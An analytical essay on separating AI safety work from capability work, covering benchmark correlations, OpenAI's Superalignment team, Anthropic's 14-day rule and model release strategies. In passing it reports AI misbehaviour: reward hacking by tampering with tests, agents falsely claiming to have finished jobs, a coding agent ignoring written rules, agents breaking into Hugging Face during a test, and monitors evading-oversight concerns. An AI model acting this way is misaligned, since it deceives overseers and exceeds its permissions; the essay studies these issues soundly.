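*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a replication. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and dropped eight that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. They then checked whether the remaining benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order.

Their results support the main finding of 2024. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. But general capability explained little of how often models refused either harmful or harmless requests, and models that refused more of one tended to refuse more of the other. The patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

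Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and a capability measure built from two knowledge tests. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, for a total of about 40, the two safety correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34. These shifts could be due to chance, but they make it hard to treat any one correlation as a fixed property of a benchmark.

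Wang and colleagues initially thought they had found a trade-off between two of their safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The researchers were independent and their study was exploratory, and they acknowledge how much the numbers depend on which models they included. They also found that models from different companies with similar knowledge scores differed in safety. This is consistent with developers' choices affecting safety separately from capability, although the study can't show the cause.

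*PropensityBench* (2025) also reports a weak correlation, about 0.10, between higher user ratings and safer behaviour in agent-style tasks that test models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour.

Safety tests that don't track capability don't necessarily measure the same property. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data to compare such tests. Many of the correlations were very low, except among the three jailbreak tests. A lab that improves one score can't assume that it has improved the others.

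### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models doesn't show the effect of a particular research project. The models in these studies differed in size, data and developer at once. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability from model to model, but a team might find a training method that makes one model repeat fewer misconceptions without changing its other abilities.

Ren and colleagues considered the obvious remedy, holding the model constant, but they argue that such norms don't last. Image recognition researchers once proposed robustness measures that controlled for general ability, and later work gradually returned to measures that didn't. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks on which extra capability doesn't raise the score. Their objection is a good one if the worry is misleading publicity, but it matters less to a research manager deciding what to fund, because she can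 hold the model constant in her own lab.

She would still have to decide which tests count as capability. InstructGPT did worse on several standard language tests but better on human preference, which by the 2024 figures is close to capability. The choice of tests therefore determines whether its training method, the most disputed technique in the field, counts as improving capability. The strict rule also requires a check that detects gains in general ability, and the check Chen and colleagues used detected only losses.

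A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important, since false statements do harm even if more capable models make fewer of them. Ren and colleagues accept this but answer that if a problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should work on problems that won't. This is sensible advice about priorities, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that the improvement will be large enough. A rank correlation shows only the order of the models, so the best one may still be far too unreliable for use in a hospital.

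A low correlation does not show that a test is relevant to safety, since a test marked at random would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, while specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. By the strict rule, specificity looks like the better safety measure, yet a model that called every record safe would get a perfect result. The official score has a similar weakness, since a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

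Differences in format can also lower the correlation between two tests. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, some of which use another language model to score the answers. Whether two tests both used this scoring method predicted their similarity better than whether they were said to measure the same thing. So when a refusal test seems independent of a multiple-choice reasoning test, the difference in scoring may be part of the reason.

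High correlations also need scrutiny. In one question from the bias test BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. But they caution that a safety concept can have several parts, so weak agreement between two tests doesn't prove that either is badly made.

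The method is therefore much better at exposing doubtful safety claims than at certifying good ones. If a lab announces a safety gain on a test whose scores have a 0.8 correlation with capability, outsiders have reason to ask whether the model just became more capable.

### How large the side effects are

Even if much safety research adds some capability, the amount may be too small to worry about. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without considering whether their work advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

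He started by guessing that 10% more capability researchers would raise the pace of progress by perhaps 3%. The gain is less than proportional because researchers get in one another's way, and because progress depends heavily on computing power, which new staff don't bring. Safety researchers aren't aiming at capability, so the same number of them should have a smaller effect. Getting from 3% to under 1% requires assuming that a safety researcher adds less than a third as much capability as a capability researcher does. If dangerous AI were otherwise five years away, a 1% faster pace would bring it forward by about 18 days.

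Christiano called this a rough argument that should give way to the facts of a particular case. Its main weakness is that it relies on averages. One idea as useful as RLHF could outweigh many projects with no side effects, and some people replied that safety researchers had produced an unusually large share of the field's best ideas. He answered that clever ideas had mattered much less than willingness to pay for larger models. He thought people concerned about safety had sped up AI mainly by acting on the insight that larger models were worth paying for, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and that they had done so deliberately.

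That answer defends the estimate but shifts the blame to the strategy of building frontier models for the sake of safety. Christiano was more sympathetic to criticism of that strategy. He argued that scaling up to study problems sooner advances capabilities more, and that much of the research could wait until the models exist anyway. He also had a stake in the question because he had worked on human feedback himself. His estimate counts people, which is less informative now that AI agents do so much of the research at labs.

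The two sides also define capability differently. Christiano pointed out that unreliable and dishonest answers keep companies from using AI, so fixing them makes products more valuable. Defenders of the strict rule reply that commercial value isn't general capability, and that it affects the pace of progress much less than direct capability work does. That distinction is clear enough on a benchmark but less clear in a company that spends its revenue on more computing power.

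Proponents of the distinction use interpretability as their favourite example of safety research that does almost nothing to advance capabilities, and they challenged critics to name a leading model that owed its accuracy to it. Critics offered Hyena, a network design intended to handle longer texts, whose inventors cited interpretability research. That is evidence of some influence, but one promising design is far from enough to show that the field as a whole speeds up capability development.

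Benchmarks don't measure one side effect of safety research, which is that it can lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. This does no harm if the research has dealt with the real danger, but if it has fixed only the visible faults, the company may release a dangerous model sooner, even though the model's capability score hasn't changed.

### Whether safety progress needs capability progress

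The capability-independent safety hypothesis is that researchers can make major advances in safety through theory and with models well behind the frontier, while capability progress contributes little to safety and may harm it. If so, many important safety results should come from universities and non-profits using older, openly available models. The rival hypothesis, which is roughly what Anthropic argued in 2023, is that new capabilities make new safety discoveries possible. In that case, important safety results should come mostly from frontier labs, soon after each new model.

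A 2026 analysis tested this on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model graded how far each one's central result depended on frontier capability, and it reached a verdict on 477:

| Dependence of the central result | Share |
|---|---|
| Needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| Models behind the frontier were enough | 52.0% |
| Stronger models helped but weren't necessary | 32.9% |
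| Needed frontier capability or access | 2.7% |

The last group contained only 13 works. It made up a larger share of the most cited quarter (7.3%) and of work with frontier-lab authors (6.1%), but the share was small in both. All 43 theoretical works fell into the first two groups, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability. Research on controlling and monitoring models had the largest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9%, probably because a weak model can do little to evade its monitors.

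The grading is rough. A human checked only ten of the verdicts and agreed with five, although the other five differed by only one grade and none involved the frontier-dependent group. The sample excludes unpublished work inside labs, where frontier dependence is probably most common, and it ends before the incidents of 2026.

A model behind the frontier in 2025 might have led the field two years earlier. The share of work in the first two groups fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to 61% in 2023, when capable chat models had become widely available, and then stayed about level. Safety research evidently used past capability progress, so the data don't support full independence. But they suggest that most safety researchers could keep working for some time on models that already exist. A lab that says it must build the next model for safety would need to name the research, most likely in monitoring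 or evaluation, that can't be done on the current one.

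## How companies have tried to separate the two kinds of work

A research manager can measure side effects project by project, but a company that wants to protect safety work from commercial pressure needs to give staff an everyday rule for separating it from capability work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried four ways to separate the two: setting up separate safety teams, promising safety work a share of computing power, moving staff out of capability work, and restricting what employees may do with a new model.

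### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

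The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run many copies of it. A system that could do this job could probably do a good deal of capability research too. One of the team's papers, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), is also useful for both kinds of work. To study whether people could supervise a system smarter than they are, the team had a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervise GPT-4 as a stand-in. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model despite being trained on its often mistaken labels. With a method that reinforced its confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The team's motive was safety, but capability researchers would also like to train strong models on cheap, unreliable labels.

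The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, saying it would integrate the members more deeply into its other research.

Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He thought it should spend much more of its effort on preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment. His team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power), and the research was getting harder to do. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

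Leike complained that his team's work was losing the competition for resources, not that it had turned into capability work. A separate team makes safety work easy to identify, which also makes it easy to underfund. Dissolving the team didn't solve this problem. If alignment is as intertwined with general progress as Pachocki says, it makes sense for alignment researchers to work alongside the people who train the models. But then nobody is responsible for noticing when safety work as a whole is short of computing power, and outsiders can no longer see how many people do it.

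Later teams at OpenAI were also short-lived. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August 2024, as Leike had in May. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving its few members to other work. In October 2026 the company dismissed the three researchers who had pressed it on monitorability, a decision thezvi called unfortunate.

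OpenAI still employs many people on safety. The groups that lasted, such as the staff who monitor its models, mostly do work the company needs to train or sell its current model, while those that didn't last were mostly looking further ahead or advising on the company's direction. The sample is small, and departures and reorganisations are common in this industry, but one would expect this pattern if commercial need decides which safety work survives.

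### Shares of computing power

The 20% promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20. If the company's computing power then doubled three times, to 800 units, those 20 units would be 2.5% of the total.

It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the share over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The same people said the team never received close to 20% and the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. A promise that vague is hard to break outright, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team talked to a reporter.

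In September 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5 to 10% of its computing resources to safety, according to MIT Technology Review. The figure covers only the resources moved, not safety's total share, and it depends on what OpenAI counts as safety.

Monitoring alone could account for all of it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes 20% as much computing power as running it, so the monitors would use about 17% of the combined total. If between 30% and 60% of OpenAI's computing power went to models and monitors of this kind, the monitors would use 5 to 10% of the company's total. That computing power would go to safety, and would probably be useful, but none of it would support the long-range research that Superalignment was meant to do.

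Capability development can also speed up while safety's share of computing power rises. A company with 100 units of computing power might give 5 to safety, then have 200 units a year later and give safety 20. Safety's share would have doubled and its computing power quadrupled, but the computing power for everything else would have grown from 95 units to 180.

The people who divide up OpenAI's research computing power also lead all of its research. In an interview covered by Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, called this allocation the hardest problem at OpenAI. He said he does as little of it as possible and that "Mark or Jakob" make the decisions about research computing, apparently meaning Chen and Pachocki. Both men are responsible for keeping OpenAI at the frontier. They may well care about safety, but a safety team that wants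 more chips has to persuade the same people a capability team does.

A budget is still easier to audit than the purpose of the work. A company that runs its own computing clusters presumably knows which job used which chips and for how long, so an auditor could add up the hours. But the auditor would then have to decide whether a run that trains a model to be both honest and useful counts as safety work, which can't be determined from the usage records.

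### Moving staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's recent attempt began with reassigning staff. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company first moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from three teams central to capability development: reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (inference teams try to make trained models faster and cheaper to run). At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that this larger group also came from the main capability teams.

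These moves suggest that the two kinds of work need similar skills. Someone who has spent years building reinforcement learning tasks knows how a model learns to exploit a badly designed one. An inference engineer knows where a monitor could read a model's activity without slowing the system down. Anthropic expected a lot from 100 newcomers within a few months, which would have been unrealistic if safety research were a separate discipline with its own methods.

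Much of the work Anthropic describes is security engineering, which takes similar skills to capability development but produces very different results. A pretraining engineer who fixes a server vulnerability isn't making the next model more capable. The company built highly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many were serious, and Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry.

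The alignment projects are closer to the old jobs. Anthropic is also improving its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to make its models better aligned. A person could move from the reinforcement learning team to one of these projects and keep editing the same kind of task for a different reason.

If the move slows the company's progress, that is a better sign that it has separated something. Anthropic seems to expect such a slowdown. In the prospectus it filed before its stock market listing, it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to the engineering blog Tech Trenches. Prospectuses list almost anything that might go wrong, so this is weak evidence of how large the slowdown would be. But Anthropic would have had no reason to give the warning if safety work and capability work were the same thing.

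Moving staff may also have slowed capability research less than the number transferred suggests. Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this helped it move people to security and monitoring. Pretraining staff are easier to spare when no run is about to start. Headcount also matters less than it did. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August. A lab could transfer 100 engineers and make up for some of them by running more agents on capability research.

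People outside the company can't easily tell whether the transferred staff are still working on safety projects six months later. An evaluator with an employee's access could check the organisation chart and ask the staff themselves.

### The 14-day rule

A company can restrict its AI agents as well as its people by limiting what staff may do with a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presented several voluntary measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. One is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Security, alignment and safety work is exempt and can begin as soon as the company has cleared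 the model for internal use. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

The rule is a response to evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, whose staff spent August to October inside Anthropic, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches. The two-week delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

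The exemption also commits Anthropic to the view that safety work can be at least partly separated from capability work. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks would have time to keep up. That works only if a company can slow capability work without slowing safety work to the same degree, which is harder to believe given Anthropic's 2023 position that the two can't be separated. The exemption is a small trial of whether Anthropic can slow one more than the other with the same model in the same fortnight.

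Some uses of the new model are easy to classify. Asking it to search a payment system for security holes is security work, and asking it for a more efficient network design is capability research. Work that goes into training is harder to classify.

Suppose that on the third day, an engineer asks the new model to reduce reward hacking by finding and repairing every coding task that rewards tampering with the tests. The repairs should make the next model more honest, so they appear to be exempt, but they will probably also make it a better programmer. Anthropic already lists improvements to its reinforcement learning tasks among its alignment measures. If these repairs count as alignment work, the new model can start improving its successor's training on the day the company clears it for internal use.

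A sensible evaluator might allow a patch that only closes a loophole and refuse one that also adds 1,000 harder tasks. This distinction would settle many cases, but closing loopholes on a large enough scale also improves capabilities.

A better automated grader is harder to classify as safety or capability work. Suppose the new model writes one that detects when an agent falsely claims to have finished a job. If Anthropic uses the grader only to test finished models, it measures honesty. If the company uses it to score attempts during reinforcement learning, the next model will become more honest and probably better at finishing jobs, because training no longer rewards false claims. The code could be identical in both cases, so reading it wouldn't show which kind of work it was.

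The rule restricts the use of the new model, but as worded it doesn't obviously restrict later use of anything made with it. Staff could build the grader as safety work in the first week and put it into ordinary training on the fifteenth day. The company could close this gap by recording which tools came out of exempt work and reviewing any new use of them.

Even testing can produce capability research. To learn whether a model could automate AI research, evaluators have to give it AI research to do. If a trial turns up a faster way to train models, the company has that method regardless of the trial's purpose. Similarly, if a new model halves the computing power needed to run the monitors, it has done safety work, but the company can also use the freed computing power for training.

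These examples all arise because the rule classifies research by what it is "aimed at". Aims are hard to check, and the rule gives people a reason to describe them favourably. A researcher on a deadline can get a useful new model two weeks earlier by calling her grader an alignment project. She needn't be dishonest, since the description may be true.

Measuring the new grader's effects would be stricter. Anthropic could train two small models, one with the grader and one without, and compare their general abilities. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues trained small models in about half an hour each, so a rough check would fit easily into 14 days. But a grader may help a large model more than a small one, and the company would still have to decide how large a gain is too large.

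### How much the rule could slow

Even if everyone classified every job correctly, the two-week waiting period would have a modest effect, because staff can keep using the previous model for capability research. The company loses only the new model's advantage over the old one during that time. If Anthropic needs a week of testing anyway before it clears a model for internal use, the rule adds only one more week.

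In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of the 14-day rule with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, though both distributions are wide. Lifland calls the effect "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique, but he wants a longer period.

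Häggström, a mathematician, is much harsher. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Even assuming, for the sake of argument, that no progress happens during the waits, he thinks the offer is absurdly small compared with not building such systems. That assumption is why his figure is higher than Lifland's, and it becomes less realistic with every capability gain that is counted as safety work.

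### Who checks the line

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic both draws the line between capability work and safety work and polices it. The blogger runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one of them twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. He concludes that a rule is only a request unless software enforces it, and he sees the 14-day rule as the same kind of written rule, applied to a whole company. In his reading, Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log. He also quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

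Amodei offered that remark as an argument for legislation, and he proposes outside evaluators for the period before any law. Tech Trenches acknowledges that the essay says an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work. Under the law Amodei proposes, evaluators with roughly an employee's access would also verify that a company's safety practices "operate as described". Anthropic had already begun giving a METR team such access in October, without waiting for a law, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month earlier, Amodei had conceded the weakness of the company's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

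The answer is sound but incomplete. An evaluator who can see the job records could confirm that no capability team used the new model before the fifteenth day. Software could enforce that restriction, because Anthropic runs the model on its own machines and can refuse access by team or by project. The company has restricted internal use of a model before. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying that the company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

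But job records don't show what a grader is for. An evaluator would have to sample the exempt projects, ask what each was meant to do, and trace where some of the results ended up. That is a lot to do in two weeks, and she can't overrule the company's classification unless Anthropic has agreed to let her. Publishing the disputed cases, with sensitive details removed, would at least let outsiders see how the company interprets its own exemption.

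### Reviewing new algorithms before training

Mathur reports that Anthropic also now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability before incorporating them into training. Capability researchers remain free to look for better methods. Reviewers consider a method's effects, regardless of what its inventor intended, so the company doesn't have to sort the work into safety and capability research.

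Such a review would have to consider advances like recurrent depth, the looping design that OpenAI introduced with Astra. Reviewers could train two small models, one with the loop and one without, and give both the same problems. They would compare how many problems each model solves without writing out its reasoning, and how often a monitor that reads the written reasoning catches planted misbehaviour. If the looped model solves more problems but the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour, the company knows roughly how much oversight it would lose in exchange for the added capability before it pays for a full training run.

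The review is close to what Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in 2025. It also comes early enough to matter, because once a company has trained a model with a new design, it has a strong financial reason to find the design acceptable.

Reviewing individual algorithms also has gaps. Several advances could each reduce monitorability by a seemingly tolerable amount but together leave very little of it. Tests on small models may miss a problem that appears only at full size. Pachocki's account of Astra also suggests that much of the loss comes from models becoming better at reasoning in general, which the review could miss entirely. Most importantly, the review protects monitoring only if it can lead to a method being rejected, so Anthropic would have to decide in advance how much loss is too much and who may reject a method that makes the next model better.

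## The case that release decisions carry most of the safety value

Much safety research, like Anthropic's review of new algorithms, reduces risk only if someone is willing to act on its results. This suggests looking for safety in a company's decisions, above all in its decision to release or withhold a model. The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can misuse a model, or suffer harm from it as a product, mainly once it is available to them.
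2. A safety finding changes an outcome only if someone acts on it.
3. Release is the point where acting on a finding costs the company most and is most a matter of choice.
4. If safety work and capability work are hard to separate, a company's decisions say more about its safety than its research labels do.

It is fairly clear that harm from misuse comes mainly after release. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that describes a "misuse chain" in which the harm follows release. A fraudster can't use a model that only the company's staff can reach, unless he steals it. Some harm does come before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

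The claim about acting on findings is close to a truism, but the action doesn't have to come at release or from the person who approves it. If a researcher finds that a model deletes users' files, for example, an engineer may fix the training the next day.

The claim about cost needs an account of incentives. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes a company's aim as

profit − χ × harm,

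where χ is the share of the harm that the company itself bears. Suppose a release would bring a profit of $500 million and cause $2 billion of expected harm, of which the company would bear 10%. The company comes out $300 million ahead by releasing the model, although the harm is four times the profit. Money already spent on training is gone whatever the company decides, but at release the revenue is close and fairly certain, so giving it up is harder than it would have been a year before. It is also a real choice, as OpenAI showed when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

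Release decisions are easier to observe than research aims, since anyone can see that a launch didn't happen. But the reasons for a decision can be mixed. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) notes that OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared misuse.

### How much is "most"?

The four premises show that release decisions matter, but not that they carry most of the safety value. An example with invented numbers helps to test that. Suppose a release carries a 2% chance of serious harm. Research detects a share d of dangerous flaws, and the company acts on a share g of what research detects, by fixing the flaw or withholding the model. The remaining risk is

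2% × (1 − d × g).

| Flaws detected (d) | Detections acted on (g) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8% |

A company that finds only 60% of flaws but acts on every finding removes 60% of the risk, while a company that finds every flaw but acts on only a quarter of its findings removes 25%.

But raising g by 0.1 lowers the risk by 2% × d × 0.1, and raising d by 0.1 lowers it by 2% × g × 0.1, so raising g helps more only when g is smaller than d. At a careful company with d = 0.6 and g = 0.9, an extra 0.1 of detection removes 0.18 percentage points of risk, while an extra 0.1 of action removes 0.12. Release decisions therefore carry most of the safety value at a company that finds many flaws but acts on few of them. Outsiders rarely know whether a company is like this, and even insiders can't measure d well, because that would require counting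 the flaws nobody found.

The example also leaves out a good deal:

- harm that happens before release;
- research that prevents flaws, which would lower the 2% itself;
- false alarms, which lead a company to withhold a safe model;
- the cost of raising d or g, since a delay may take weeks and a better test may take years;
- any link between d and g, such as clear evidence making action more likely, or a company fixing cheap flaws and ignoring expensive ones;
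- partial measures, such as releasing the model to a small group;
- what rivals do if the company holds back.

If each release carries a 1.7% risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over 20 independent releases is 29%, compared with 15% if the risk per release is 0.8%.

### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) announced that the company would publish a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withhold the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was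 right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem.

In May, OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects after each step. The versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the project, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

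Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had helped select the samples. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. A centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extreme ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

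None of this stopped OpenAI from publishing the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat and that motivated people could build such a model without its help. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI.

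Opinion at the time was divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language, some of whom suspected a bid for publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research can't progress sustainably unless researchers consider how people might misuse released models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

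GPT-2 is stronger evidence that a lab can release a model in stages than that doing so prevented harm. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the staging worked or that the model was mostly harmless from the start. The case also doesn't show how a company behaves when a finding is clear and a lot of money is at stake, because OpenAI had no GPT-2 business to lose.

### From staged release to structured access

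Shevlane identifies two weaknesses in what OpenAI did. Smaller models are worse at everything, so limiting size blocks good uses along with bad ones. Once people had downloaded a version, OpenAI could neither control how they changed it nor take it back.

He thinks any attempt to publish part of a technology will have similar problems. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users couldn't do anything with the model as published, but they could get full use of it by finding substitute code online. Attempts to control the timing of a release can also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

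Shevlane proposes structured access instead, in which people use a model without getting a copy of it. The developer controls who uses the model and for what, and prevents users from modifying or reproducing it to escape those controls. OpenAI, for example, let customers use GPT-3 to extract keywords, banned spam, and judged uses such as social media posts case by case. It could monitor customers, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

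The case that release decisions carry most of the safety value is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Under structured access, a company can still restrict a hosted model after launch, so the original approval is one of many chances to act. With open weights, the approval is nearly the last chance, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the developer also can't monitor how people use the model.

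Who can use a model depends on more than whether its weights are published. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability from access, which also depends on money, skill and usefulness. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000, while an easy chat window can let a malicious person with few technical skills use even a closed model. A company that reviews the launch carefully but treats price and interface as product details has left out part of the release decision.

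Recent proposals mostly concern who should qualify for access. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours monitored access for verified defenders, a middle position between a closed circle and general availability. Its example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks identities and has grown to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access to the most capable systems based on legitimate need, with logs that trace every use to an accountable party. It also sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

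All these schemes give someone a lot of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy of the model doesn't give the public any collective say over how people use it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had earlier proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report. Without such a board, the company that profits from a release also chooses who may examine the model first.

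### Research can create the option of a safe release

A company that can detect a danger but not fix it must either release a dangerous model or withhold it. Research can add a third option, which is to release the model after repairing the flaw or building a filter that blocks the harmful use. Structured access also depends on this kind of research, because someone had to work out how to recognise misuse and resist attempts to copy the model.

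In the invented example, suppose research halves the underlying risk from 2% to 1%, while the company still detects 60% of flaws and acts on a quarter of those it detects. The remaining risk is 0.85%, nearly as low as the 0.8% that came from acting on every finding when the underlying risk was 2%. Research can therefore make a company much safer even if its judgement at release is poor.

A defender of the release argument can reply that a repair helps only if someone uses it, and a company that ignores warnings may also decline to install a filter that could annoy customers or slow the product. This is a fair reply for safeguards that hurt the business, and the release decision matters most for these. The reply fails for repairs that customers want anyway. An agent that no longer deletes files, for example, will probably reach the market whoever approves the launch.

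### Rivals may fill the gap

Withholding a model achieves little if a rival soon offers an equivalent. Commey examines this by asking whom a delay actually delays. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−λt).

His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model or use a foreign one, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would add more to the defenders' abilities than to these attackers'. But opportunists, who would never have looked for a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release, and they may do enough damage to justify withholding the model.

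Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access is best in 8% of cases when he varies the assumptions a little and in 32% when he varies them a lot. These shares aren't probabilities, and his model can't determine what a company should do. It does show that the argument "a rival will release it anyway" is incomplete unless it specifies which users the rival's model would reach, and when.

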